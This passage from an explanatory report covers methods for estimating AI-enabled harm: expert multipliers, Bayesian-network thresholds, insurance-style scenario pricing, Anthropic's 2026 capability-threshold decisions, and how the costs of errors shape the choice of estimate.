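Most of the uncertainty still comes from the experts' estimate of the multiplier. In the worked case, ten incidents leave the old rate uncertain by about 32% (1 ÷ √10). If the multiplier is as uncertain as the experts' prior, its uncertainty is 71%. Relative variances roughly add, so the multiplier accounts for about five sixths of the variance of the result. Doubling the length of the old record would reduce the overall uncertainty from 77% to only 74%.

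Because the experts estimate only the change, the incident data also count just once. If AI doesn't change the number of criminal groups, for example, that factor keeps its value from the data. In practice the separation between data and judgment is imperfect, because the experts see the baseline and then give a new value, not a ratio. An expert who thinks the baseline is wrong may correct it without saying so, and the simulation will treat the correction as an effect of AI. Asking for the ratio would avoid both this error and the spurious decreases in the table.

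New incidents play no formal part in the estimate because Murray and colleagues consider AI incident reports too scarce and not necessarily informative about newer models. They would instead use real-world harm as a check. If a risk model predicted a tenfold increase but annual losses hardly changed, they would re-examine the model's factors.

An estimator can also treat the result as a prior. If the estimate of 4.5 incidents a year has the same relative uncertainty as the experts' prior, the new prior is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.44. After 2 incidents in six months, the estimate is 4 ÷ 0.94, or 4.2 a year. This uses all the evidence in the worked case once, because the ten old incidents set the baseline, the experts set the multiplier, and the two new incidents correct the product.

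### Where the multiplier breaks down

Multiplying the averages of several factors underestimates their average combined effect if the factors tend to rise together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI triples both the number of attackers and their success rate, and an even chance that it changes neither. Each factor doubles on average, so an estimator who treats them as independent predicts a fourfold rise. The true average is (1 + 9) ÷ 2, or fivefold. With three such factors, the estimator would predict an eightfold rise, when the true average is fourteenfold.

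SaferAI's method captures some of these links. Experts judge each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and the computer draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so an expert who expects AI to help everywhere contributes high values for every factor. The method leaves out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Modelling every link would take a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of factors. Jackson and colleagues count 10 pairs among five factors and 45 among ten.

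Some omissions make the risk estimates too high. The nine cyber scenarios assume that attackers have full use of the AI with no safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. In the phishing example, screening by the firms cancelled a fourfold increase in attacks. Nobody has measured whether the upward or the downward errors are larger.

The benchmarks cause a different problem because the curve from score to risk stops once AI can solve every task, which is where the estimator most needs it. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks with room at the top for this reason, but several older hacking tests had little room left by April 2026. Adding harder tasks means the experts have to estimate every factor again. The human experts were also least sure about the highest levels of ability, which nobody had yet observed.

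The baseline also goes out of date. Most of the statistics behind the nine scenarios cover the two or three years before 2025, when criminals made little use of AI. The workshop participants warned that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will get harder to find attacks that didn't involve it. Uplift will then be measurable only in trials that give AI to some people and not to others.

An aging baseline can cause double counting again. Suppose older models had already raised the worked case's rate by 60% when the ten incidents happened, and experts say the new model makes incidents four times as frequent as they would be without any AI. Multiplying the baseline of 2 incidents a year by 4 gives 8, but that baseline already includes the older models' effect. The right answer is 2 × 4 ÷ 1.6, or 5 incidents a year. The experts need to know which AI systems the baseline includes.

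For a new kind of harm, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of inexperienced hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. With no past attacks to multiply, someone has to estimate the number of attackers and attempts from scratch.

### Bayesian networks for thresholds

AI developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead of estimating harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' thresholds for hacking. Most are yes-or-no tests that use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. A few include numbers. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. A 2023 draft from OpenAI proposed a doubling of the speed at which attackers work, but the company later dropped that threshold.

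Many companies also compare a new model with existing AI systems instead of a world without AI. If each of five successive models raises a harm rate by 30% over the one before, no single step looks large, but the rate ends up at 3.7 times its starting level.

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no test with a probability calculated by a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. SaferAI also stores its scenarios in such networks, but uses them mainly to multiply a chain of factors. Jackson and colleagues' network would include the defenders' measures, and new evidence about any variable could change the probabilities of all the others.

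The worked case gives a small example. Suppose a regulator considers six or more incidents in a year intolerable, and there is a 60% chance that criminals have access to the new model. Without access the rate stays at 2 a year and the chance of six or more is 1.7%. With access the rate is 8 and the chance is 81%. The overall chance is

0.6 × 81% + 0.4 × 1.7% = 49%

If the developer restricts the model and the chance that criminals have access falls to 10%, the chance of six or more incidents in a year falls to 10%. The network can also be used to estimate access from incidents. If that many occur, the chance that criminals had access rises from 60% to 99%.

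The network gives expert opinion an equivalent sample size, as a gamma prior does. Suppose an expert estimates that a step succeeds 30% of the time and is confident enough that the estimate counts as 10 observed attempts. If 5 of the next 10 real attempts succeed, the estimate becomes (3 + 5) ÷ 20, or 40%. Jackson and colleagues would weight each estimate by the expert's confidence, but the SaferAI study suggests that confidence is a poor guide to how much weight an estimate should get.

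The proposal has practical limits. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. The inputs may also be biased, because security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate the threats they protect against. The network only estimates the chance of crossing a threshold, so someone else has to set the threshold.

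### Pricing scenarios that have not happened

Neither method helps with harms that nobody has thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding them, based on American terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind direction.

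Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write scenarios of AI harm and an independent group of underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. An agency would add these estimates to those for observed harms, publish the total and start again with a new scenario.

They divide harms into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. Each round moves a harm from the last group to the middle one. An analyst who uses only past events still takes some account of imagined ones, and notices each with probability π. The expected annual loss that this analyst misses is

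(1 − π) × yearly frequency × average loss

Suppose the 2 old incidents a year in the worked case cost $1 million each, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. Underwriters estimate that a written scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $300 million, which adds $3 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a π of 0.2 counts only $0.6 million of that $3 million and misses the other $2.4 million.

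Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' figures are right on average. Without that assumption, this calculation doesn't show what an analyst loses by ignoring imagined harms. In their model, an analyst also can never do better without the exercise. The hurricane panel after Katrina shows that experts can all err in the same direction.

The terrorism exercise is also a weaker precedent for frequencies than for losses. In it, insurers estimate what an attack would cost, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. They don't estimate how likely the attack is, which gave terrorism modellers the most trouble. A very detailed scenario makes the likelihood harder to estimate, since the chance of a bomb on one particular corner is almost zero. The underwriters have to treat the scenario as an example of a class of events, and the agency has to make sure that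 the classes don't overlap, or it will count the same risk several times.

### Anthropic's two decisions in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. On 24 February 2026, the company released an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. The policy required Anthropic to explain how a much more capable model affected its earlier risk assessment, and it did so in the system card of 7 April.

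A doubling of the pace would be a slope ratio of 2, and Anthropic's measurements ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so they could not by themselves rule out that the threshold had been reached. Anthropic therefore relied on its judgment that AI-accelerated research had not caused the gains to conclude that it had not been reached. Its evidence on the model's research ability included tests on set tasks, an internal survey and examples of work where the model fell short of the company's researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

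On hacking, the company acted on much less evidence of harm. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of what the model could do in tests, without waiting for attacks, and said its safety policy had not required it to do so.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the acceleration threshold. The policy counts both observed and expected speed-ups. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company's pace had about doubled.

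Both decisions rested on expert judgment, but the judgments pointed in opposite directions. In April, a judgment about causes led the company to a lower estimate than the measured trend suggested. In November, a forecast led the company to treat a threshold as crossed, although it said that observations of current models did not show this. Company employees made both judgments, which are hard for outsiders to check. The November decision is easier to defend procedurally, because the threshold is meant to prompt safeguards in time, and a threshold that requires observed acceleration can be crossed months before anyone confirms it.

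### The cost of being wrong

Whether to act on a possible rise in risk depends on what each mistake would cost. An estimator should advise acting when

chance that the risk has risen > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed rise)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the chance of a rise has to exceed 50% to justify acting. If missing a rise is four times as bad as a false alarm, 20% is enough. In the worked case, the mixture of "no change" and "jump" gave a 46% chance of a jump after 2 incidents, so a regulator using the 20% limit would act and one using the 50% limit would not. Someone who started with a 20% chance of a jump would be at 17% after the same 2 incidents and wouldn't act under either limit.

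The same reasoning applies to the choice of a single number. Suppose the cost of an error grows in proportion to its size, but an estimate that is too low costs more per incident than one that is too high. The best estimate is then a percentile of the distribution. If underestimates cost nine times as much, for example, it is the 90th percentile, because 9 ÷ (9 + 1) is 90%. For the distribution with a mean of 5.3 incidents a year, the estimates are:

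| Cost of an underestimate, compared with an overestimate | Percentile | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50th | 4.9 |
| 3 times | 75th | 6.8 |
| 9 times | 90th | 8.9 |
| 19 times | 95th | 10.3 |

Analysts should apply caution at the end of the calculation. If they multiply the 95th percentiles of three independent factors, the chance that all three are really that high is only 1 in 8,000. The result would be too extreme to guide a decision, and nobody could tell how cautious it was. They can instead simulate the whole distribution using central estimates, then choose the percentile that suits the decision.

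A high percentile suits thresholds because a serious harm may be impossible to reverse, while a regulator can lift an unnecessary restriction. An insurer pricing AI liability has more reason to use the mean, because a premium has to cover expected claims, expenses and a margin for uncertainty. The insurer loses money if the premium is too low and customers if it is too high, but can correct either error when policies come up for renewal.

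The margin matters more after a jump than in ordinary insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 100 groups of firms like the one in the worked case, each with 5.3 expected incidents a year. If it knew the rate exactly, the total would be about 533 incidents with a standard deviation of 23, or 4% of the total. But the groups all face the same new AI systems, so an error in the estimated rate would affect all of them. This shared uncertainty raises the standard deviation to about 268, or 50%, and selling more policies hardly reduces that percentage. The insurer therefore needs more capital, a limit on how much it will pay, or a reinsurer (an insurer for insurers).

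Estimates like SaferAI's describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, but this insurer also needs to know how much worse than average a single year could be. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the most extreme losses separately, and note that some decision-makers would rather know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

### What the 2026 workshop left open

The 22 specialists at the workshop also thought that the right estimate depends on how it will be used. Jackson and colleagues report that thresholds may need cautious assumptions and upper limits, while a rough or low estimate may be enough to choose between two defences. Existing methods don't easily produce an upper limit. They add up a handful of scenarios, which cover only part of the possible harm, so the total tends to be too low. Taking a high percentile for each scenario still leaves out the scenarios that nobody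 modelled.

Many participants expected that estimators would need several models with different assumptions. An answer deserves more trust when the models agree on it, and estimators can see which assumption matters by looking at where they disagree. Two models might give very different totals for annual damage but rank three defences in the same order, and that ranking would be enough for someone deciding where to spend money.

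Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with better records, since they can check every forecast within days. Models of catastrophic AI harm have no such record, and building one would require catastrophes to happen. The workshop's substitutes were partial. Estimators can check how much the answer changes when an input changes, and they can test individual steps in a model through trials that compare people with and without AI.

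Participants also wanted estimators to keep a list of each model's assumptions and the evidence for them, and to update the model when an assumption fails, not only on fixed dates. The release of a much more capable AI system would be one reason to update. Estimators following this practice would have caught the aging baseline and the saturated benchmarks, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give the new evidence.

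Jackson and colleagues think it would be good to combine experiments, incident records and expert judgment in future, but they found no agreed method for doing so. They concluded that principled ways of choosing and combining these sources "remain an open problem".
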